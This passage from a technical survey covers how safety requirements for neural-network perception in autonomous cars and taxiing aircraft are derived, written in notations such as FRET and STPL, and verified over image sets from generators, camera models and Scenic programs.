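A weakest assumption or a correct contract can serve as φ in the modular pattern. A probability from a confusion matrix supports the claim about the whole vehicle more directly, but it applies to one network on one distribution of images. In her slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu calls this an average-case analysis. She answers the objection that the data may be unrepresentative by saying that the system should be safe at least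 in the average case. The analysis therefore gives stronger grounds for rejecting a system than for accepting one. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that combines the two kinds of result. Given a minimum probability that the whole system must achieve, it computes a perception contract that permits occasional errors.

Real networks often fail to meet worst-case conditions. For an aircraft on the right and heading right, the TaxiNet requirement permits only estimates that lead to a left turn. Under the published error rates and controller rules for the version with five position intervals, an aircraft in the outermost interval on the right and heading right has about a 20 per cent chance of getting a different command, which leads to failure in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated the probability that TaxiNet would break the assumption that refers only to estimates,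 if that assumption were used as a run-time monitor. The probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A manufacturer whose network fails the requirement has to improve the network, change the controller so that it tolerates more errors, or settle for a probabilistic claim.

Every result also inherits the errors of the dynamics model. All three models above leave out disturbances such as wind or a sloping surface, so a vehicle that starts in the centre and steers straight stays there, whereas a real aircraft or car would drift off. As a result, a network that output "on the centre line, heading straight" for every image would meet the weakest assumption for the corridor, the one for TaxiNet and the contract for the lane. If the lane model allowed a sideways push of up to 10 cm per step, the estimate at x = 1 would have to be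 at least 0.2 metres, and the constant output would no longer meet the contract. Engineers can use such a trivial network to test a dynamics model. If the network meets the computed requirement, the model probably leaves out a disturbance that matters.

The conditions also refer to true states, which are not inputs to the network. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verifiers therefore cannot prove perception contracts. A proof would have to link each state to all the images it could produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs such a link for simple cases. It describes how an image changes geometrically as the state changes and computes bounds on the resulting pixels, so that tools that analyze states can also cover the images. The paper demonstrates the method on benchmark control tasks,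 where geometry determines much more of the image than it does on a rainy road.

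## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

Whether engineers derive φ by hand or with a program, it is a limit on errors, such as "at least one detection in the 20 frames between 100 and 52.5 metres". Two test teams could still disagree about whether a network meets this limit, for example if only one of them counts a box that covers half of the stopped car as a detection. Engineers should settle such questions before testing starts, because afterwards the developers know which answer would let their network pass.

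### What the requirement has to fix

The table completes the stopped-car requirement with illustrative values.

| Field | Stopped-car example | Why the requirement needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quantity and its ground truth | Presence of a stopped car in the lane ahead, according to a positioning receiver in that car | Without a reference, nobody can call an output wrong |
| Conditions of validity | Dry highway, daylight, up to 25 metres per second, approach from beyond 100 metres | The 20 frames follow from the speed and the brakes |
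| Error measure and tolerance | The network's box must cover at least half of the car's true box | Exact agreement almost never occurs |
| Duration or pattern of errors | No more than 19 misses in the 20 frames | One miss is harmless, but 20 in a row cause a crash |
| Permitted probability and its unit | One approach in a million | The same number is a different limit per frame, per hour and per approach |
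| Confidence in the evidence | 95 per cent | A network can pass a small test by luck |
| Behaviour outside the conditions | Report "unknown", so that the car slows to 15 metres per second | The car will sometimes meet other conditions, and at that speed its radar is enough even on a wet road |

Ground truth from human labels is less certain than it looks. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels agreed with their first only 81 per cent of the time. Cars are probably easier to label than web pages, but nobody can test a limit of one error in a million against labels with a higher error rate.

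The reason for stating conditions goes back to a formula by Zave and Jackson, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification of the component and R for the requirement on the whole system. In the example, D includes the dry road, S is the limit on misses and R is "no collision". A supplier who receives S without D cannot know that S is not enough on a wet road.

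The probability depends on the conditions too. Pai points out that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness has to come from the images. The failure probability is the share of images on which the network is wrong, with each image weighted by how often it occurs:

P(failure) = Σₓ P(x) × e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of image x, and e(x) is 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The same network can have different failure probabilities in Phoenix and Oslo because P(x) differs between the two cities.

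Pai's figures also show that a limit's value depends on its unit. The aircraft's safety assessment starts from a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for losing the "no entry" alert. It sets a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for overlooked signs, then halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs. An engineer who copied the first number into the network's requirement without its unit would set the wrong limit.

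The confidence level in the requirement determines how much testing it needs. If a network detects the stopped car in all 100 test approaches, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than 3 per cent of approaches.

### What engineers write today

Published requirements rarely contain all of this. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that systematically derives requirements for a machine-learning component from system requirements. They discuss AMLAS, a process developed at York for assuring such components, which covers what developers need to demonstrate but not how to write the requirement. They also found no agreed formal definition of robustness and few practical ways to trace system requirements down to a trained model. They consider a complete specification impractical and recommend a partial one that defines the key properties, with monitoring during operation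 to cover the gaps.

Requirements for neural-network perception have no standard form either. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) compares natural-language sentences, user stories, use cases, diagrams, data sets and formal specifications, and proposes its own table. A later worked example from the British standards body, BSI (2025), applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to an object detector and includes refining its safety requirements.

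### A chain of requirements for lane centring

Later in 2025, the York group published *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) to fill part of this gap. It follows a requirement from a car down to its neural network. The car keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. The network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers.

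They write requirements on the machine-learning component with a sentence template:

[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The context is the part of the operating domain in which the requirement applies, and the input number is the number of frames over which engineers evaluate it. The template covers most of the fields in the table above, but not the source of the ground truth or behaviour outside the context. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe "confidence" both as the share of time for which a condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement, and leave the details to later work.

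Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, recall is the share of real markings that the network detects, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in lateral position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
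| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Network component | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detected marking |
| Network | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Network | The mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 metres |

The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, so a centred car has 0.95 metres on each side. An error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres on the nearer side. The 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, which implies 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels about 44 metres.

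### Checking the chain

The calculations in this part are not in the study. They test whether each number follows from the one above it.

To get from 143 frames to an accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist. They start from a failure probability p, apply a growth factor of 1.05 and require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their result is p < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Multiplying p by 1.05p, 1.05²p and so on for all 143 frames reproduces it:

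p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(143×142/2) ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.027

But with p = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame on and reach about 28 in the last, so they cannot be probabilities. Other assumptions about persistence give very different limits for the same target.

| Assumption about errors in successive frames | Highest permitted p | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
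| 5 per cent more likely with each frame, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 per cent more likely with each frame, without a maximum (reproduces the study) | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| Once an error starts, it lasts for all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

If the frames were independent, a network that was wrong 86 per cent of the time would be good enough. So the required accuracy depends almost entirely on how errors persist from frame to frame, and the study gives no data to support the factor of 1.05.

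Shahbeigi and colleagues derived a required accuracy of 0.973 but settled on 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They justify the lower figure by balancing the derived value against architectural safeguards and offline validation results. Because they do not say how much either contributes, a reviewer cannot check whether 0.889 is enough.

They add that a probability cannot deal with systematic failures, which are certain to persist until someone fixes them. Developers must eliminate these failures, and must repeat the safety process if validation finds any that are reproducible. This is sensible, but meeting the accuracy requirement does not show that they have eliminated them, because a network that always fails on one road in ten can still pass.

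Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude from the limit of 94 frames without a detection that the share of such frames may be at most 0.798. Since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, they appear to treat the frames as independent here, though not in the accuracy calculation. The share also includes frames in which the network correctly reports no marking, because the tracker receives nothing from those either. The limit is therefore partly a requirement on the road. At 31 metres per second, 94 frames cover 29 metres, so any stretch of that length without markings violates the limit, however good the network is.

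To set the recall and precision requirements, Shahbeigi and colleagues explored combinations of errors that satisfy two limits, the 0.798 and the earlier 0.027, but they do not show the combinations. On their own, the two limits would allow a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.87, so the required recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 must rest on some further assumption. These two requirements also make the accuracy requirement redundant. For every 100 markings it detects correctly, a network that meets both misses fewer than 10 and reports fewer than one false marking, so its accuracy is above 0.90 on any test set.

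The requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but the square of an error in metres is in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. Squaring 0.66 metres would give a limit of 0.44 square metres, but even that would not be enough, because limiting the mean does not limit the largest error. Suppose the network places both markings 1 metre too far left in 200 consecutive frames and makes no error in the other 9,800 frames of a test. The mean squared error is 0.02 square metres, although the car has been 1 metre off for two seconds.

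The unit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also unclear. Shahbeigi and colleagues apply it to a run of 143 frames, and an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. If each run failed with that probability, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, about 320 times the limit on perception.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a longer paper, which may resolve some of these points. Until then, a manufacturer could reuse the structure of the chain but not its numbers. It could also avoid the weakest step by keeping the 143-frame limit as the requirement on the network and testing the network against that limit on complete sequences. Accuracy would then be a target for developers, and the safety argument would not have to depend on it.

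### Error measures that reflect danger

Even a correctly derived accuracy would count every error equally. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work showing that high recall does not make a network safe and low recall does not make it unsafe. In the lane-centring study, a false marking closer to the car than the real one is among the most critical errors, and one further away is less critical, although both lower precision by the same amount.

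The usual score for bounding boxes has a similar fault. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A prediction that covers only the left 32 columns has an IoU of 0.8. One that contains the whole pedestrian but is 80 pixels wide and equally high has an IoU of only 0.5.

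Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, point out that the lower-scoring prediction can be the safer one. If the car's planner treats everything outside the box as free space and keeps no margin, the car may steer into the part of the pedestrian that the higher-scoring box leaves out, but it will never hit a pedestrian who is completely inside the box. They therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one.

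Developers can also use this definition to correct boxes that are too small. For every training image in which the predicted box leaves out part of the label, they measure how much the box must grow to contain the whole label. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the largest factors are 1.9 for the width and 1.2 for the height. A small program then enlarges every box by these factors while the car is driving.

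They translated the argument for this remedy into logic to check whether it was complete. The goal was that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in the operating domain. The argument supported this goal with the claims that the enlarged boxes cover the labels in the training data and that the training data represent the operating domain faithfully. The proof failed because a label might not cover the pedestrian. It succeeded once they added the claim that each label covers its pedestrian and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Reviewers of the informal version could have accepted both original claims with full confidence and wrongly concluded that the goal was certain.

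The proof still depends on the claim about the training data, which assumes that whatever holds for the network on every training image also holds on every image in the operating domain. Cheng and colleagues deliberately made this claim extremely strong to keep the example simple. A complete requirement would also limit how far the box may extend beyond the pedestrian, because a box that fills the whole image satisfies the definition of a safe detection. With a factor of 1.9, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide gets a box 76 pixels wide, so someone on the pavement may seem to be standing in the road.

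### One requirement in four notations

The notation determines which of these details engineers can express and whether a program can check them. The versions below describe the same requirement: when a stopped car comes within 100 metres, the network detects it in that frame or one of the next 19, in all but one approach in a million.

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a set of sentence patterns for ordinary English:

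When a stopped car comes within 100 metres, the perception network SHALL report a car within 20 frames.

Anyone can read this requirement, but a person has to decide what counts as reporting a car. Shahbeigi and colleagues find EARS insufficient for machine learning because its patterns don't cover performance, robustness or dependence on data. Their example is a requirement that a lane detector "SHALL output the detected lane positions" when markings are visible, which a detector would meet even if the positions were wrong.

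FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts a stricter form of English and translates it into logic. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe its five fields: scope, condition, component, timing and response. It had no field for probabilities until Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added one. The requirement can now read:

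```
upon car_within_100m PerceptionNetwork shall
with probability >= 0.999999 within 19 ticks
satisfy car_detected
```

A tick is one frame here. The number is 19 because FRET also counts the frame in which the condition becomes true. With 20 ticks, the requirement would allow a first detection at 50 metres, which is too late to stop. The word "upon" starts the count once, when the car comes within range. "Whenever" would start a new count in every frame while the car is within range, so the network would have to keep detecting it.

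Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability after "shall", so that it applies to the response once the condition has occurred. They also considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would apply to the condition and the response together. If only one drive in a million included a stopped car, a network that never detected one would then satisfy the requirement.

FRET could express 334 of 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation project. Most of the others needed time limits that FRET lacks, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". A more serious limitation for perception is that FRET cannot refer to individual objects. The variable `car_detected` is either true or false for the whole frame, so if there are two cars ahead, detecting either could make it true.

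Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) solves this problem. As *PerceMon* (2021) explains, its formulas can refer to every object in a frame, to its class and to the network's confidence in it, and can store the time of one frame for comparison with later ones. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds regions of the image and their overlap. Suppose the test data contain both the true objects and the network's boxes, and label a stopped car "Entering" in the frame in which it comes within 100 metres. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is:

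□ ∀g@x. (C(g) = Entering ⇒ ◇(F − x ≤ 19 ∧ ∃d. (C(d) = Car ∧ Area(g ⊓ d) ≥ 0.5 × Area(g))))

The symbol □ means "in every frame", and ◇ means "now or in a later frame". For every true object g, x stores the number of the frame in which g enters, and F is the number of the current frame. At most 19 frames after g enters, the network must output a box d of class "Car" that covers at least half of g. TQTL could express everything except this overlap condition, so a box on the wrong side of the image would satisfy a requirement written in TQTL.

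The probabilities in STPL are the network's own confidence values, so the formula contains no failure probability. A program can check whether one recorded approach satisfies the formula, and engineers then count the failures over many approaches.

Some STPL requirements can be checked without ground truth. In one example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. A KITTI recording violates this requirement because an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian after two frames. They relate the requirement to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, where the sensors detected the pedestrian but the system did not settle on a class for her and so could not predict her path.

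Requirements that follow an object from frame to frame depend on a tracker giving each object a unique number. If the tracker swaps two numbers, the check may attribute the error to the classifier. Checking arbitrary formulas can take too long, so the software handles only part of the language.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a language that refers to objects by their properties and looks back in time instead of forward. In this language, the requirement could be:

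G ∀y ∈ Obj ((stopped_car(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ 52.5) → previously detect(y))

Here G means "at all times", Obj is the set of real objects, and "previously" includes the present frame. The predicate detect(y) is true if the network reports a car within a distance ε of y's true position. The tolerance ε is in metres, which suits a planner better than a tolerance expressed as a share of a box's area. This language has no way to state a failure probability either.

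This version starts from the last point at which the car can still stop, so it can give a different result from the FRET version. Suppose another car pulls out and stops 60 metres ahead. The FRET condition becomes true only then and allows the network 19 more frames, by which time the distance has shrunk to 12.5 metres. The network can therefore satisfy the requirement too late to prevent a crash. The last version allows only the four frames from 60 to 52.5 metres. The FRET version is safe only if its conditions exclude cars that pull out.

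### When a formula does not mean what its author intended

A program checks a formula as written, even if the formula misstates the requirement. Bensalem and colleagues state in words a robustness requirement that if an image contains a pedestrian, small changes to the image must not change the detection. Their formula says that for any two similar images there exist two reported objects, y and y′, such that if the network classifies y as a pedestrian, it also classifies y′ as one. Under the usual reading of the symbols, this is true whenever the network reports an object it does not classify as a pedestrian, such as a parked car, because choosing that object as y makes the "if" part false. A network could therefore stop detecting the pedestrian after a tiny change to the image and still satisfy the formula.

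The English version of a requirement can also be wrong. In one of the aviation requirements that Mavridou and colleagues formalised, a runway intrusion detector must work with a probability greater than "0.99%". Read literally, this would let it miss 99 out of 100 intrusions. The FRET version gives the probability as 0.9999.

Mavridou and colleagues tested FRET's translations by generating random models and comparing each formula's result with the result the English fields should give. This exposed an error in their own formulas that they say manual inspection could easily have missed. Such a test checks that the formula matches the structured sentence, but not that the sentence matches what the engineers wanted. Checking the second match for 21 requirements took about 30 hours of discussion with their industrial partner, the aerospace group RTX. A quicker check is to run each formula on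 a few recordings for which engineers already know the right verdict, including one from a network that never detects anything.

All of these notations also leave their basic terms for someone else to define. One of the RTX requirements reads:

```
whenever idealConditions SensorSelection shall
immediately satisfy q_hat = q
```

The estimate q_hat has to equal the true value q exactly, which is reasonable in a model with a few discrete values but not for a distance in metres. The requirement puts no limit on q_hat when conditions are not ideal. Before it can be applied to a camera, someone has to decide which images count as `idealConditions`.

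## Defining which images the requirement covers

The stopped-car requirement applies on a dry highway in daylight, between 100 and 52.5 metres from the car. Someone has to turn this description into a set of images, or a distribution over images, before a test team or a verifier can use it.

Engineers can alter real photographs within limits that keep them recognisable to people, or train a generator that turns a few physical quantities into images. They can also describe the scene and the camera mathematically, or learn the condition for which images are covered from the network's inner layers. Whichever method they choose, the assurance case also needs a claim that the constructed images represent those the camera will record in the operating domain.

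### What people can still recognise

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from ordinary photographs in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They propose that if a change to an image does not alter a person's decision, it should not alter the network's. This allows far larger changes, such as a thick layer of frost, than the pixel neighbourhoods of local robustness do.

They first needed a scale for the size of a change. The settings of an image editor are unsuitable, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a bright one makes it harder. They used a measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares a changed image x′ with its original x and equals 1 if no quality is lost. The visual change is

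Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

and they set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.

To select the changes, they used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of ways in which light, weather, objects and the camera can interfere with computer vision. Two public software collections contain 50 kinds of image change, and 45 of them correspond to a hazard on the list. Hu and colleagues tested eight: colour shift, colour jitter, contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. For each, they define two requirements:

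- Correctness-preservation: on changed images with Δ ≤ t_c, the network is at least as accurate as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: on changed images with Δ ≤ t_p, the network gives the same answer as for the original at least as often as it does after very slight changes.

Prediction-preservation does not require labels, because it compares the network's answers only with each other.

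The thresholds t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 participants recruited online. They saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose between "car" and "not car". For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 changed images, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δ, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the value of Δ at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and set t_c to that value. They found t_p the same way, using how often people kept to the same answer.

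For frost, t_c was 0.84 on photographs from the ImageNet collection and 0.61 on the much coarser images in CIFAR-10. Engineers therefore cannot reuse a threshold for a camera with a different image quality.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, while one trained on CIFAR-10 lost eight points when the contrast changed.

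The test itself explains part of this result. A classifier passes only if its estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so accuracy would have had to be about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals. ResNet50 scored 99.53 per cent on the originals, so it would have needed more than 100 per cent on the noisy images to pass. A manufacturer that adopted these requirements would have to permit a small loss of accuracy and justify its size.

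Both requirements also compare the network with its own results on the original images. A network that answers "car" for every image never changes its answer and never loses accuracy, so it meets both. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim that the network is accurate on the original images.

### Whether human ability is the right bar

Hu and colleagues argue that a network which takes over a human task should at least handle the image changes that people handle without trouble. Measuring this human standard also takes little time. Participants viewed the changed images for a total of only 1,000 seconds per kind of change, whereas labelling a training set of 100,000 images could take 600,000 seconds.

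The limits on perception errors in φ depend on the car's speed and brakes, not on human eyesight. Suppose frost reaches a Δ of 0.9 while the highway car is travelling at 25 metres per second. People no longer recognise cars reliably at that level, so correctness-preservation does not apply, yet the car still has only 20 frames to detect the obstacle. The manufacturer has to either make the car slow down, as a human driver who could barely see would, or extend the requirement to images in which people cannot reliably recognise cars.

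The experiment also differs from driving. A participant saw one still photograph for a fifth of a second, while a driver watches a car approach for several seconds and may recognise it through thicker frost. If so, the thresholds are too lenient on the network. On the other hand, they may be too strict for a car that can tolerate 19 misses in a row. Human performance is a reasonable basis for choosing which changed images to test, but the number of errors the network may make on them still has to come from the hazard analysis.

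### Images from a generator

Changed photographs give engineers a finite set of test images. A generator can give a verifier an infinite set that it can search. Serrano and colleagues, who had ruled out a purely mathematical specification of a pedestrian, train a network G, called a decoder, to draw the image that a car's camera would record at a given distance d from a lane marking and a given heading θ. The perception network P then estimates d from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one function and tries to prove that

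for every (d, θ) in the chosen region, |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

The inputs are now a distance and an angle, so engineers can write the set X from the verification query as two intervals. They also know the ground truth for every image, because d is one of the inputs.

Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. They divided the region into 400 cells and ran the verifier on each. It proved the requirement in 55 per cent of the cells, found a counterexample in 14 per cent and reached no conclusion in the rest. The verification took 208 hours in total. Each counterexample is a position of the car, so engineers can see where the network fails without interpreting an image.

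In a second experiment, the lane marking had gaps of varying width. The decoder received an additional input z, whose effect it learned from the training images, and changing z widened or narrowed the gap. Even with the tolerance doubled to 0.5 metres and a perception network redesigned to handle the gaps, the verifier proved the requirement for only 37 per cent of the cells.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to the closed loop of an aircraft taxiing on a runway. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two noise inputs for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.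 A verifier computes the range of possible steering commands in each of 16,384 cells, and a second calculation determines where those commands can take the aircraft.

The resulting guarantee covers every image the generator can produce. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a small heading error stays on it and is close to the centre within 16 seconds. An aircraft that starts near the edge and pointing outwards may leave the runway.

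To make this possible, Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitates it, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

One of Katz and colleagues' smaller generators drew the runway only as it looks between two dashes of the centre line. This fault, called mode collapse, is common in GANs. Verification would not reveal it, and the proof would not cover any image with a dash in view. To detect the fault, they searched for the generated image closest to each training image and measured the distance between the two. These distances were clearly larger for the faulty generator than for the one they chose.

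They also narrowed the range of the noise inputs from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] after the first verification results showed unrealistic images near the limits. They checked that the generator could still produce images close to the training images. A reviewer should ask for such a check whenever engineers narrow the input set after seeing a result, because safety is easier to prove over a smaller set.

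### Physical quantities instead of noise

No one can say what weather or light a noise value of 0.8 corresponds to, so it is unclear which conditions a proof over a generator's noise inputs covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes this to a conflict of aims, since developers design the noise inputs to produce variety, whereas verification needs a tight set of images tied to physical conditions.

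In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the noise inputs with physical quantities, such as lighting. Engineers choose a range for each quantity, and the proof applies to conditions within those ranges. The researchers tested the idea on emergency braking with 32-by-32-pixel images from the CARLA simulator. They divided starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The table also contains their results for an older GAN, which they analysed with the same procedure. Structural similarity compares each generator's images with simulator images it was not trained on, and is 1 for identical images.

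| | Older GAN, grey images | New generator, colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.449 | 0.823 |
| Cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a crash | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided cells | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time in GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The analysis of the GAN is complete, but the GAN's images have little in common with the simulator's. The new generator has undecided cells, nearly all of which Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. If an assurance case reported only the number of undecided cells, the GAN proof would look better even though it is less informative.

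The number of safe cells also overstates what either proof shows about perception. In the vehicle model, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and at 7.93 with full braking. A calculation from these constants suggests that the car stops in time from about 39 per cent of the starting states even if it never brakes, and crashes from about 32 per cent even if it brakes fully at once. The network can affect whether the car crashes only in the remaining 30 per cent or so. Dreossi and colleagues found a similar region in their own braking model.

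For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Its average error on simulator images is 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for the original. In about ten GPU-hours, their procedure verified 120 cells with the smaller network and 10 with the original. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that can be verified for more cells.

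### Exact camera geometry

A camera's geometry is well understood, so for a simple enough scene engineers can calculate the images instead of training a generator. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define the requirement through a set of states of the world and an observation process that gives the possible images for each state. Their program, Tiler, divides the states into small tiles and bounds the network's error on each:

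1. It finds the range of correct outputs for the tile, from l to u.
2. It computes a range for every pixel that is wide enough to include all images from the tile.
3. A verifier bounds the network's output for those pixel ranges, from l′ to u′.
4. The error is then at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

For example, suppose a tile contains the camera positions between 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the centre line, and the network's output for them lies between 0.9 and 1.3 metres. The error on this tile is then at most 0.3 metres. The largest of these error bounds over all tiles bounds the error for the whole set of states.

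This approach also handles ambiguous images without anyone having to choose a label. If two camera positions produce the same image, both count as possible ground truths, and the program measures the error from the one further from the output.

Yang and Rinard applied Tiler to 32-by-32-pixel images, with the camera up to about 2 metres from the centre line and turned by up to 60 degrees. They report good accuracy for the vast majority of states. The scene consists of a flat road in a single shade of grey, three painted lines and a black sky. An image that included a shadow or another car would be outside the set.

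In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model a landing aircraft's camera as a neural network. A point at sideways distance X and forward distance Z appears in the image at a position proportional to X/Z, but the networks that most verifiers accept cannot compute division exactly. They avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state using the points in the image where the runway's lines begin and end. A network with hand-set weights can then draw the rest of the lines. They connect this network to the controller and pass the combined network to an ordinary verifier.

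Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise learned models of perception because researchers have tested them only on samples. Their own camera model is exact only for an ideal camera and a runway made of two lines, in an image whose pixels are either 0 or 1. It does not include fog, runway lights or a scratched lens.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies the same principle to much more detailed scenes. It uses Gaussian splats, which represent a place as many soft, coloured blobs, usually fitted to photographs. The method computes constraints on the pixels that hold for every camera position in a continuous range. It is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which works on scenes made of flat surfaces. With such a model, engineers could cover every view along a stretch of real road. They would need a new model for each road and a separate argument for objects that were absent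 when the photographs were taken.

### Programs that describe scenes

Most road scenes are too varied for such calculations, but engineers can still describe them precisely enough for testing. Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, present a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator turns each scene into an image. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. Without the lines that load a map and choose a lane, one for the stopped car could read:

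```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'CloudyNoon')
ego = Car on lane.centerline
stopped = Car ahead of ego by Range(52.5, 100)
require ego can see stopped
```

Here `ego` is the car with the perception network. Each run picks a place in the lane, a distance between 52.5 and 100 metres, and one of two kinds of weather. The last line discards scenes in which something blocks the view. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) shows how a program can also specify the behaviour of moving traffic, such as a badly parked car that pulls out in front of the tested one.

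*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that the Scenic language has an exact mathematical meaning, so a Scenic program can serve as a precisely defined model of the environment. In *ScenicProver* (2025), Vin, Horowitz and colleagues use Scenic programs this way to generate assurance cases.

A scene program provides the probabilities P(x) in Pai's formula for the failure probability, and their accuracy depends on its author's choices. Suppose a network misses the stopped car in 1 per cent of clear scenes and 9 per cent of cloudy ones. The program above chooses both kinds of weather equally often, so the measured miss rate is about 5 per cent. If the sky over the real highway is clear 90 per cent of the time, the rate there is 1.8 per cent. In a region where the sky is cloudy more than half the time, the program would underestimate the miss rate. Weather records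 can correct this error, but there may be no records of how often a stopped car is half in shadow.

### Conditions learned from the network

Some conditions are easy for a person to recognise but hard to express as camera positions or scene programs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* presents a method for learning such a condition from examples. It examines a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

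People label images by whether the road bends right. Engineers then train a small classifier to predict these labels from the values in one of the network's last layers. The verifier ignores everything before that layer and searches for layer values that the classifier classifies as a right-hand bend and that lead to the forbidden output.

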